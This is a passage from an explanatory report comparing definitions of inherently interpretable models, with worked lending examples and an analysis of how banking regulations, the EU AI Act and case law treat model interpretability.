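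In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each list, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names, written by a language model, averaged 3.98 out of 5, while names written by other annotators in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs had chosen them, so the annotators weren't approving every plausible name. In direct comparisons, the library's name had a 62% probability of beating a human one.

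This phase covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. Guide Labs acknowledges that the study doesn't validate each concept and that some need specialist knowledge. A more basic limitation is that the word lists came from labelled training passages, and no annotator used Steerling itself. The study supports the claim that the concept names fit the text people would expect them to fit. It doesn't test whether the trained model uses "mortgage lending" in the same sense. For that, Guide Labs relies mainly on a language-model judge.

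### What experts do differently

Most of these participants were not experts and had little time. The bird studies took between 7 and 14 minutes on average, depending on the method. Researchers also chose unfamiliar material so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results. A bank's model validator, by contrast, would know about lending and have more time to study the model.

Finding real experts is becoming harder. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) first sought participants for *From Curiosity to Caution* on public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI literacy. In interviews, they found that most of these respondents knew much less than expected from their scores and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers started again, recruiting through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts.

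Naqvi and colleagues had 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP to explore data about passengers on the Titanic. On ten questions afterwards, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident. With so few people and such varied scores, the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers' observations are more informative. Novices went through the plots thoroughly, whereas experts skimmed them to check ideas they already had. The researchers warn that novices may rely on the tool too much and experts may become too rigid. The study used a post-hoc method and participants no older than 30, so it is only indirect evidence about how an experienced validator would read an additive model.

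A more direct example comes from the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the model's coefficients, noticed that the one for bathrooms was far too high, and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that flaw. They write that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped the researchers find the model's weakness before the experiment began, although it distracted people who were pricing one apartment after another.

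## Definitions put to the same test

The apartment experiments suggest that whether a model is interpretable may depend on who is reading it and what they want to know. Some recent definitions start from a particular user, one starts from a particular question about the model, and one starts from where the readable parts sit in the computation. The same model can meet one of these definitions but not another.

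### Why no single property will do

A definition wouldn't need to mention users if all the models people accept as interpretable shared some mathematical property. Räz looked for one shared by linear models and decision trees and found none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. The only functions in both families are constants, and a constant model would give every borrower the same risk.

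Another difference is that people can understand a linear model from its formula, but a tree's formula is little help until they know how the tree divides up the borrowers, which the diagram shows.

Räz also examined multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that combines the two. It adds up bent lines, shaped like the output of a ReLU unit, and products of such lines. The procedure that picks the final model penalises both extra variables and extra splits, but there is no theory for how much weight to give each. This also makes it harder to construct the single scale that a threshold would need. Räz notes that mathematical proofs also take many forms, yet people can check whether a given proof works.

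### Predicting the output

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if two routes always lead to the same answer. In the first, the model makes a prediction and someone translates it into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the inputs into the user's terms and the user makes the prediction. The paper calls this condition inference equivariance.

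Suppose the toy lending policy stores an applicant as (1, 0, 1), meaning up-to-date payments, a low credit score and a low LTV. The model outputs 1, which means "approve". A loan officer who reads the translated features and also says "approve" has matched the model on this applicant. The model is completely interpretable to that officer if they can match it on all eight possible applicants, and partly interpretable if they can match it on only five. The translation also has to be sound. If it turned both 0 and 1 in the first position into "up to date", the officer couldn't tell which applicants the model rejects for missed payments.

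Barbiero and colleagues accept that, in principle, "any function is interpretable", because some user and some translation might make the two routes agree. With unlimited time, the loan officer could predict a large network's output by doing all its arithmetic. The definition therefore excludes nothing until someone specifies a user and limits how much work that user can do.

Checking every input is also impossible for models with many features. (The paper says that 100 yes-or-no features have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, but they have about 10³⁰ combinations, far fewer than the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms.) The paper proposes finding a smaller set of concepts that keeps all the information relevant to the prediction. If a model uses its 100 features only to work out three yes-or-no concepts, the officer has to check just eight combinations. Someone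 still has to check that the model works out the concepts correctly.

### From one condition to four, and then three

The next version of the theory added more conditions. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a user's ability to predict the output "essential (but not enough)". They define interpretable models as those that meet four conditions. They call these symmetries, because each describes something that stays the same under certain changes:

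- The user can predict the model's output.
- The model keeps only the information that the task needs.
- The model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
- The model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a lender reviews an application by hand if exactly one of two databases lists the borrower as employed. Write x and y for the two records, with 1 for employed and 0 for not. No linear formula can give both kinds of disagreement a higher score than both kinds of agreement, because in any linear formula the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) add up to the same total as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A formula with one bend can do it:

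x + y − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

This gives 1 if the records disagree and 0 if they agree. In the paper's version of the example, the model is interpretable to a researcher who can reason about such bends but not to a student who can reason only about linear formulas. A real student could memorise the answer for each of the four possible cases, so the example depends on an assumption about how the student thinks.

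By June 2026, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, had reduced the list to three conditions, each with a mathematical test. Prediction is no longer a separate condition because they consider simulatability part of the condition about functions.

The first is that the model's concepts must rank cases in the same order as the user's. If a loan officer thinks one borrower's income is more stable than another's, the model must too, but it doesn't have to agree on how much more stable.

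Under the second condition, only concepts the user shares may affect the prediction. If stable income and rising debt are the only shared concepts, two borrowers with the same values for both must get the same predicted risk.

The third condition again concerns the class of functions. For a user who can handle only straight lines, the value at any point must equal the average of the values at equal distances on either side. In the toy additive model, the LTV curve is 0 at 75, 0 at 80 and 2.5 at 85. The average of the values at 75 and 85 is 1.25, not 0, so the curve fails even though it has only one bend.

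The paper's comparison of existing methods, like the star template, rates designs rather than finished models. Linear models and decision trees get no credit for any of the three conditions because, Barbiero and colleagues explain, they merely assume that their input features are concepts people understand. That is a fair criticism of a tree that splits on single pixels. But a lender can check whether staff understand credit scores and LTV, and if they do, the toy linear model can meet all three conditions.

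Steerling-8B, by contrast, gets full credit for the second and third conditions and partial credit for the first. The credit for the second is hard to justify. Steerling's predictions also depend on unnamed concepts and a residual, so two texts with identical named concepts can get different predictions. Barbiero and colleagues left the unnamed concepts out of the computation when they tested how far Steerling's predictions depend on the named ones, so their favourable result doesn't cover the whole model.

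They argue that once the assumptions about the user are fixed, interpretability is a formal property that needs no user study. User studies should instead inform the choice of assumptions. This division is sensible, but it depends heavily on those assumptions being right. The study by Slack and colleagues suggests that even small linear formulas may be too hard for many users.

### Five conditions for one kind of question

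Guide Labs ties its definition to a kind of question, such as how much each concept added to a word's score. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the question comes with a set of permitted changes, a tolerance for error and a minimum coverage. A model is inherently interpretable for that question if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
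2. Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a permitted change, within the tolerance, before anyone runs the model with that change.
3. Validity: training prepared the model for such changes.
4. Interpretation: the variables' names accurately describe what they contain.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least the minimum share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

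The toy ReLU network shows why the permitted changes matter. For the applicant with a score of 650 and an LTV of 90, the local linear model adds 0.6 percentage points of risk for each point of LTV. If LTV falls to 80, the linear model correctly predicts that the network's estimate will fall by 6 percentage points, from 19% to 13%. If LTV falls to 70, it predicts a drop of 12 percentage points, but the estimate falls by only 9, because unit B switches off at an LTV of 75. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the explanation passes for a ten-point change in LTV but fails for a twenty-point change.

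The agreement condition is harder to apply to the words in a prompt. Guide Labs defines a word's importance as the change in the output when a blank replaces the word. Anyone who calculates this directly has already run the model with the word blanked out, so nothing is left to predict. The condition becomes a real test only if several words change at once, or if a quicker method estimates the effect.

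The definition's reference to training also affects who can apply it. A bank's model validator who receives only the finished model can test agreement by changing inputs, but can't judge validity without training records.

Because the definition covers only specified questions, outsiders can test a claim based on it more easily than a claim to understand a whole model. But the label "inherently interpretable" is misleading if it is used without stating the question. Guide Labs counts training with some words hidden as a way to make a model inherently interpretable for questions about its input. A language model trained this way could qualify even if nobody could interpret anything inside it.

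### Parts on the computation path

Gao and colleagues test for causal necessity by checking whether a model's interpretable parts lie on the computation path. But every neuron that contributes to an output lies on that path, even in a network with random weights.

The criterion is therefore circular as a membership test. Anyone applying it must already know which parts people can understand, and the test is supposed to establish that.

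The criterion does exclude explanations that sit outside the model, but an engineer could get around this by rewiring the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a trained model's internal signals into many features, and Gao and colleagues class it as post-hoc. If an engineer made the model's predictions pass through the autoencoder, its features would lie on the computation path. They would then qualify as intrinsic if people considered them interpretable, even though nobody would understand them any better. The rewiring would make the features faithful to the new model, possibly with some loss of accuracy, so the criterion seems to test mainly for faithfulness.

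Guide Labs' nativeness condition is almost the same as this criterion, but the separate condition on names adds something else to test. The symmetry theory has a milder form of the problem, because it assumes a class of functions that a user can reason about. If the only evidence for including linear functions is that people call linear models interpretable, the argument is circular. Experiments can avoid this by measuring which functions people can reason about.

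### Why claims of inherent interpretability need checking

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) criticizes both the intrinsic and the post-hoc approach. It follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in treating inherent interpretability as a claim that needs to be verified, because designers often constrain only part of a model.

Attention is one of their examples. In older language models, attention weights applied to the outputs of a recurrent network that had already mixed the words together, so a high weight at the position of "escrow" could reflect information from neighbouring words. Neural modular networks have a similar weakness. They answer a question by assembling a short program, such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is readable, but each step is itself a neural network, and there is little guarantee that the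 "filter" step filters anything.

Post-hoc methods do no better in their account, and researchers keep proposing them and then debunking them. Methods that score the importance of inputs often disagree with one another, and how faithful they are depends on the model and the task. Researchers using probes, which test whether a model's internal signals contain information such as parts of speech, have found correlations as strong in untrained models as in trained ones.

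Madsen and colleagues also object to intrinsic models because many companies can't build their own and have to choose between basic ones, such as decision trees, and more accurate ready-made networks. This objection is weaker for lenders, who can use ready-made additive models.

The paper describes three alternatives. Designers could train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it, although a separate explainer may learn to encode the prediction in the explanation. They could train a model so that it is easy to measure how faithful an explanation is. Or they could have the model explain itself, but there is little evidence so far that such explanations are faithful, since models learn to write what people find convincing.

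To make faithfulness measurable, researchers hid some of the input during training, as Guide Labs later did with Steerling. This worked with general-purpose language models such as RoBERTa without changing their architecture.

In 2024, Madsen and colleagues presented this as an alternative to both existing approaches. Guide Labs, whose authors include Madsen, now gives it as an example of inherent interpretability because the definition has changed.

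### Four models compared

The verdicts in the next table are this report's own reasoning, not published results. They assume a loan officer who understands every feature, has ten minutes and a calculator, takes ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, and can reason about a sum of up to ten straight-line effects. For the five conditions, the question is how the output responds to a single change, with a tolerance of zero and a minimum coverage of 80%. The home-lending network is the version with 62 regions, before merging.

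| Definition | Linear, 10 features | Linear, 1,000 features | Home-lending network | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer can predict the output | Yes | No | No | No |
| The three symmetries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guide Labs' five conditions | Yes | Yes | Within one region | For last-step changes, if unnamed concepts count |
| Interpretable parts on the computation path | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its units count | Yes |
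| Räz's degree of interpretability | High | Lower | Lower | Very low |

The officer needs under two minutes for the small linear model and nearly three hours for the large one. The network has 55 features and two layers of five units, so it takes 305 multiplications, or about 51 minutes. Most lists class it as opaque, yet a person could work through it in less than a third of the time the large linear model takes. Using each of Steerling's eight billion parameters once would take about 2,500 years.

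The large linear model passes the symmetry theory's test for straight lines but has far more than ten terms. Barbiero and colleagues give a rule with a thousand conditions as an example of something no human can meaningfully process. The network fails because its function has bends. Steerling fails because its unnamed concepts and residual also affect the output.

Guide Labs' conditions do not limit the number of variables, so they treat both linear models alike. Each coefficient gives the exact effect on the output of changing its variable, whether the model has 10 coefficients or 1,000, as long as the training data cover that change. The network's local formulas are just as exact if the change stays within one region. In Steerling, the effect of changing a concept at the last step is also exact, but the model is certain to reach 80% coverage only if the unnamed concepts count, and those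 have no names to check.

Räz's account doesn't settle which of the two middle models is more interpretable, because each is simpler on two of the four dimensions. The network has fewer inputs than the large linear model (55 versus 1,000) and fewer parameters (316 versus 1,001), but it has bends and interactions, which the linear model lacks.

All the definitions accept the linear model with ten features, which was never in dispute. They disagree about the others, partly because each one leaves some decisions to whoever applies it:

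| Definition | What someone must decide first | A decision that would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | The user, the translation, the time allowed and the inputs to check | With an hour, the officer can predict the network's output |
| The three symmetries | The user's concepts and the functions the user can reason about | Without a limit on terms, the large linear model passes |
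| Five conditions | The question, permitted changes, names, tolerance and coverage | With a minimum coverage of 90%, Steerling fails |
| Computation path | Which parts people can understand, and how much information may bypass them | If nobody can interpret its units, the network fails |
| Degree of interpretability | How to weigh the four dimensions, and the minimum degree | If size matters most, the network beats the large linear model |

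Experiments can inform some of these decisions, such as how many terms a loan officer can handle, but others are policy choices. No experiment can show whether 80% coverage is enough, for example, because that depends on how much harm the unexplained part could do.

A company that sets its own tolerance and minimum coverage after measuring its model can always pass. Madsen and colleagues recommend starting with a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness that works for every method of the same type. Fixing the thresholds in advance as well would make the test stricter. For example, a minimum coverage of 85% would test Steerling only if someone had set it before Guide Labs measured the model's coverage at 87.6%.

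## Laws and supervisors: whether the category can carry a rule

A lawmaker who wants lenders to use inherently interpretable models has to decide questions the formal definitions leave open, such as who must understand the model and how much of it may stay unexplained. Lawmakers and bank supervisors have mostly avoided these questions. They let banks choose the kind of model and ask them to understand their models, explain their decisions or manage their risks.

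### Guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had been their main guidance on the risks of using models. The new version, SR 26-2, is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

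Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and banks should test complex models more rigorously. This gives banks a reason to prefer small models. But the regulators don't define complexity, so a bank could defend rating the home-lending network as more complex than a linear model with 1,000 features, or the reverse.

The guidance mentions interpretability when discussing conceptual soundness, which is whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. Validators can examine the theory behind some models, but the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. They don't define these measures, so a bank could presumably use SHAP plots as well as coefficients. The guidance treats interpretability as one of several ways to check a model and doesn't require any model to be interpretable.

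The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), so a bank that wanted to use Steerling-8B would have to work out its own controls. The regulators call these technologies novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

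These changes weaken one argument for interpretable models. In 2021, Sudjianto and Zhang, who worked at Wells Fargo, recommended them partly because black boxes can be harder to defend to regulators. They cited an OCC handbook that told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating the risk of AI models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that handbook, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, so they may still issue more specific guidance.

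### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 13 requires providers to make such systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The Act doesn't specify which kinds of model meet this standard, so a provider could try to meet it with a points table, or with a deep network and post-hoc explanations.

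Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system harms them. The lender must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, agentliability-eu's guide for companies, points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part. The provider's instructions under Article 13 are supposed to give the lender the information it needs to explain the decision.

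According to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a July 2026 amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a rejected borrower can use Article 86 before then.

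The amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the Act's requirements start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using an opaque network from 2026 without meeting Article 13. If the lender replaced it with a small decision tree in 2028, the tree would have to comply.

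Very simple methods may fall outside the Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system exclude some simple prediction methods, such as using a past average as the forecast. If a lender's model fell outside the definition, Articles 13 and 86 would not apply to it. The exclusion depends on how basic the method is, but borrowers may still need an explanation of a basic method.

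### A refused phone contract

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Rudin complained in 2019 that nobody knew whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's highest court considered a dispute over such an explanation in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

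The contract would have cost €10 a month. According to the judgment on BAILII, a legal database, the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer indicated very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated the customer as not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should receive at least the following:

- the personal data used in the assessment
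- the mathematical formula
- the value the customer got for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value

For a lender with a points table, this would be the whole table and the applicant's own row of points. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so the customer could check whether the explanation was true.

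The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to relevant information about the procedure and principles behind the decision, in a concise and intelligible form, so that they can contest it. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a right to an explanation instead of the algorithm. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, a court or authority can examine it in private. The Court also thought it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

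That is a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce for almost any model. A lender with an opaque network might therefore comply, while one that only sent borrowers the formula of a large logistic regression might not. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, however, a points table helped people more than counterfactuals did. The law doesn't require an interpretable model, but a small one could make compliance easier.

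### Texts that come close to naming the category

*Managing explanations* (2025), which Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, comes closer to a rule about inherently interpretable models. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements and advises financial supervisors. The paper gives decision trees and additive models as examples of such models. It suggests that regulators could, in principle, require banks either to use "inherently explainable" models for critical decisions or to add sufficiently informative explanations to black boxes.

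The second option greatly weakens the requirement, because a bank could keep its black box and add SHAP. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would also let a bank use complex models that fall somewhat short of the standard, if those models perform clearly better than simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent testing and human oversight.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, they suggest a stricter output floor, which limits how far the bank's own model can reduce that amount below the standard formula's result. Suppose the standard formula gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $60 million. With a floor of 75% of the standard amount, the bank must hold $75 million. If the floor were 90% for complex AI models, the bank could keep its opaque model but would have to hold $90 million. The regulator would still have to decide which models were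 complex enough for the higher floor.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that there is a natural cut-off for explainability. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may get the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and how much is enough depends on the context and on who is asking. That answer works in a discussion between a bank and its supervisor, but it is harder to write into a ban, because the bank has to be able to tell whether a particular model is legal. Terminology also varies: the paper uses "interpretability" for understanding how a model works and "explainability" for understanding why it gave an output, while the American standards agency NIST uses them roughly the other way round.

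The paper also reviews six guidelines from five countries, only a couple of which mention explainability explicitly. Under one of the strictest provisions, from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, a bank must not consider a model it bought from another company fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. The provision doesn't name a type of model, but full understanding is a demanding standard. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, American regulators accept that a vendor might not share its code or method, and expect the bank to validate the product anyway.

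In a 2025 paper, the international association of insurance supervisors suggests several options for insurers. They could use only AI systems that are simple and explainable, or use complex ones only to challenge and adjust traditional models. They could also consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations. The association leaves it to insurers and supervisors to decide which models are simple.

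### Rudin's proposed ban

In 2019, Rudin proposed a firmer rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, a company that sold a black box could be held accountable if somebody produced an equally accurate interpretable model, and the sale might even count as false advertising.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, Rudin's list of three if-then rules was about as accurate. It also needs fewer inputs, which leaves less room for clerical errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

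COMPAS also shows why the ban would need a careful definition of a black box. Rudin uses the term both for models too complicated to understand and for models their owners keep secret. Experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning method, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. If secrecy alone makes a model a black box, the company could comply by publishing COMPAS instead of replacing it. Because publication would end the licence income, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that anyone can use.

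Under the ban, finding one interpretable model that performs as well is enough to disqualify a black box, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Finding the best sparse model can be computationally very hard, and a lender that wants to keep its network has little reason to search thoroughly. The regulator would also have to specify how close two models' performance must be to count as the same. On the FICO credit data, for example, the performance gap between Sudjianto and colleagues' network and its merged replacement was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

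Rudin also proposes a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Organisations would have to try such methods, and regulators would see the size of any accuracy gap. A lender could still make its neural network look necessary by comparing it with a badly tuned decision tree, though Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this. A regulator could do more by letting outside researchers build competing interpretable models from the same data, if borrowers' privacy allows it.

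Deciding whether the rival is interpretable is harder. Rudin's definition varies by field, so lawyers could argue over it in every case. The network's owner would say that the rival was just as opaque, and the court would need a test of which models count as interpretable to decide.

### Why equally accurate models may be common

The ban would achieve little if equally accurate interpretable models were rare. Rudin argues that they often exist because many different models can predict about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the best model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and the margin is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 11% is in the set. When the set is large, Rudin expects it to include at least one interpretable model.

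Suppose one in a million possible models is simple enough to read. A Rashomon set of ten million accurate models would contain about ten of these if simple models are as common among accurate models as among the rest, but they may not be. If a decision depends on whether two databases disagree about a borrower's job, no linear formula can represent it, even if ten million accurate networks can. A set can also be large because it consists of slight variations on one complicated model.

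The Rashomon argument is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, though the lender still has to find one. The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and that understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. Large language models are a harder case, since removing the unexplained residual from Guide Labs' test model made it clearly worse.

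If several models qualify, the ban doesn't determine which one the lender should use. For the borrower with a score of 650 and an LTV of 80, the toy linear model predicts a risk of 17%, the additive model 14% and the tree 11%. All three are easy to explain, and if they were equally accurate overall, all three would be legal. But if the lender rejected anyone above 15%, the borrower would be rejected under the linear model and accepted under the other two.

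### The economic case against simple models only

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, question whether regulators should insist on simple models. They treat regulation as a game between a lender, who builds the model, and a regulator, whose goals differ slightly. For example, the regulator may care more about differences between ethnic groups or about losses in a recession. The regulator can't understand a complex model in full and sees only a simple summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables.

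The regulator can either restrict the lender to models simple enough to see in full or allow any model whose summary is acceptable. Blattner and colleagues prove that in the second case, the lender will follow the regulator's wishes for whatever the summary shows and its own for everything else.

Suppose the regulator can check only how a model uses credit scores, and half of the borrowers at every score have a high LTV. The regulator thinks a high LTV should add 4 percentage points to the estimated risk and a low one should subtract 4. The lender prefers to add or subtract 3. If the regulator allows only models based on the credit score, every estimate is 4 points from the regulator's ideal. If it allows any model that uses credit scores properly, every estimate is 1 point away. The restriction is better for the regulator only if the lender would add more than 8 points for a high LTV or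 subtract points for it.

So simple models are worth requiring when they lose little accuracy, or when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's. Otherwise an audit works better, provided it examines what the two disagree about. In one of the paper's examples, a lender counts a home-equity credit line in an applicant's favour because such borrowers usually repay. The regulator sees it as a warning sign because they repay less often in a recession. An audit that checks only past defaults won't affect how the lender treats credit lines.

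Blattner and colleagues then tried these rules on credit-bureau data. The lender's model consisted of boosted trees with over 500 features, trained on more than 200,000 borrowers. They compared approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants:

| Rule | Gap in approval rates, percentage points |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 |
| Very simple models only | About 3.5 |
| Any model, audited with a general summary | 0.9 |
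| Any model, audited for group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse, so both the lender and the regulator preferred the audited complex models.

This is good evidence against restricting lenders to very simple models, but it doesn't cover all interpretable models. The simple model was a linear regression on a few variables. An additive model with pair terms can use many more features and might have lost much less accuracy. The targeted audit also depends on a regulator who knows what could go wrong. An auditor looking for ethnic disparities might never notice a strange rule about home-equity credit, which someone reading the whole model could find by chance.

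Rudin would ban a black box only when an interpretable model performs equally well, so the lender would give up no accuracy. The result therefore contradicts the ban less directly than it seems to. The two sides mainly disagree about how often an interpretable model performs equally well. The economic argument is strongest against a rule that requires simple models however much accuracy they lose.

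### Three rules for one network

Suppose a regulator tests three draft rules on the home-lending network, which has 55 features and ten units. None of the three is existing law.

- Under a class list, lenders may use only linear and logistic regressions, decision trees and additive models.
- Under a size limit, they may use any model with at most ten features and 50 numbers, such as coefficients.
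- Under a question test, they may use any model if their staff can correctly predict how it will respond to changes in applicants' details.

The lender can present the network in other forms without changing any predictions. For example, it can present it as a decision tree with a formula in each final group, or as a logistic regression whose only input, called "internal risk score", is the network's own output.

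| Form of the same model | Class list | Size limit | Question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Fails | Fails | Depends on the staff's answers |
| Equivalent decision tree | Passes, if trees may contain formulas | Fails | Same questions, same correct answers |
| One-input logistic regression | Passes | Passes | Same questions, same correct answers |

### A list of model classes

A class list is the easiest rule to apply, because a lawyer can compare the model's name with the list. But a lender can change the name by rewriting the model as an equivalent tree, which can have up to 1,024 final groups. The regulator could exclude trees of that size, or trees with questions that combine many features, but then it would be limiting structure as well as class.

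The one-input regression is harder to exclude. The regulator could forbid inputs that come from another model, but that would rule out credit scores, which nearly every lender uses. The regulator would then have to decide which calculated inputs borrowers and loan officers understand well enough. Even if no lender tried to get around the rule, it would still allow a huge linear regression and reject a tiny neural network.

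Lists also go out of date. A regulator who had copied the list in Molnar's 2019 textbook would have barred lenders from using the depth-limited boosted trees that the 2025 edition accepts. EU lawmakers faced a similar problem in 2026, when they assigned codes to types of AI system to show which ones an inspection body is qualified to assess. They sorted most machine-learning systems by the data the systems process, so a logistic regression and a deep network for loan tables would get the same code. They also added a code for emerging technologies that the other codes don't cover.

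Someone has to decide when to add a model to the category, and the people who know most about the model often have a stake in that decision. A bank that wanted to add sparse ReLU networks could cite their star ratings, but those ratings came from people who had developed tools for interpreting such networks.

### A limit on size

Software can check a size limit, and the limit also applies to model types not yet invented. But the regulator must first decide what to count, because a model's size depends on the form in which it is written. The home-lending network has 316 weights and constants, but its 62 formulas contain 3,472 numbers. A model made of thousands of shallow boosted trees looks enormous if the trees are counted, but manageable if it is shown as plots. If lenders may choose which form is counted, they will choose the one with the lowest count.

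A lender could also pack more into each feature by combining the network's 55 features into ten weighted mixtures and fitting a linear formula to those. The new model might pass with 11 numbers, but nobody would know what a point of "mixture 4" meant. A person, rather than the counting software, therefore has to judge whether the features make sense.

The number should rarely need updating, because human memory doesn't change when a new kind of network appears. But research does not support any particular number. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the same limit of about seven items as Rudin, but many participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues struggled with fewer features than that. For newer designs, it isn't clear which items to count. For Steerling-8B, they could be the concepts behind one prediction, all the concepts in the model or its eight billion parameters.

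A size limit strict enough for everyone to understand the model may also have the drawback Blattner and colleagues warn about. The regulator could grant exceptions when a larger model performs clearly better, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest. Someone would then have to judge, for each exception, how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra size.

### A test with set questions

In a question test, the lender would first submit the model and whatever its staff use to understand it. An examiner would then pick applicants and ask questions such as these:

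- How much would this applicant's estimated risk fall if LTV dropped from 90 to 80?
- What is the smallest change that would turn the rejection into an approval?
- Which of the applicant's details could change without affecting the decision?

The examiner would run the model only after the staff had answered, then compare its output with their answers. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation would have failed because it pointed to the opposite of the actual assessment.

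For the home-lending network, the staff could answer the LTV question exactly with the applicant's local formula, after checking at most ten conditions to make sure the formula still applies. Questions about all borrowers, such as whether a higher LTV ever lowers the estimated risk, would require a computer.

The regulator then has to decide which tools the staff may use. If they can run the model on the changed application, they will get every what-if question right, even for a network that nobody understands. If they have only a calculator and ten minutes, small models are more likely to pass. If they can use explanation software but not the model itself, the test also measures the quality of the software. In that case, a black box with a very good explanation could pass and a linear model with 1,000 features could fail. The regulator would no longer need to decide which models are inherently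 interpretable.

An examiner can calculate how many questions to ask. If an explanation gives the wrong answer for 5% of applicants, its chance of being right about all of 59 randomly chosen applicants is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So a perfect score on 59 questions is fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 5%. At ten minutes per question, the test takes almost ten hours for one kind of question. A random sample will also rarely include the strange cases where models fail, like the small apartment with three bathrooms, so the examiner should add some.

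If a lender knows the questions in advance, it can prepare an explanation that works only for those questions. The examiner can prevent this by choosing new applicants and new changes each time. It is harder to prevent lenders from lobbying for easy questions or a generous margin of error. Blattner and colleagues suggest choosing questions according to the harm the regulator wants to prevent, such as unequal approval rates or losses in a recession.

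Questions about loans needn't mention any technology, so they can outlast several generations of models. They will need revising when lenders collect new kinds of data or regulators discover new kinds of harm. Examiners are the larger expense. They need access to the model and enough skill to ask revealing questions, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that financial authorities will have to train staff to understand even inherently interpretable models.

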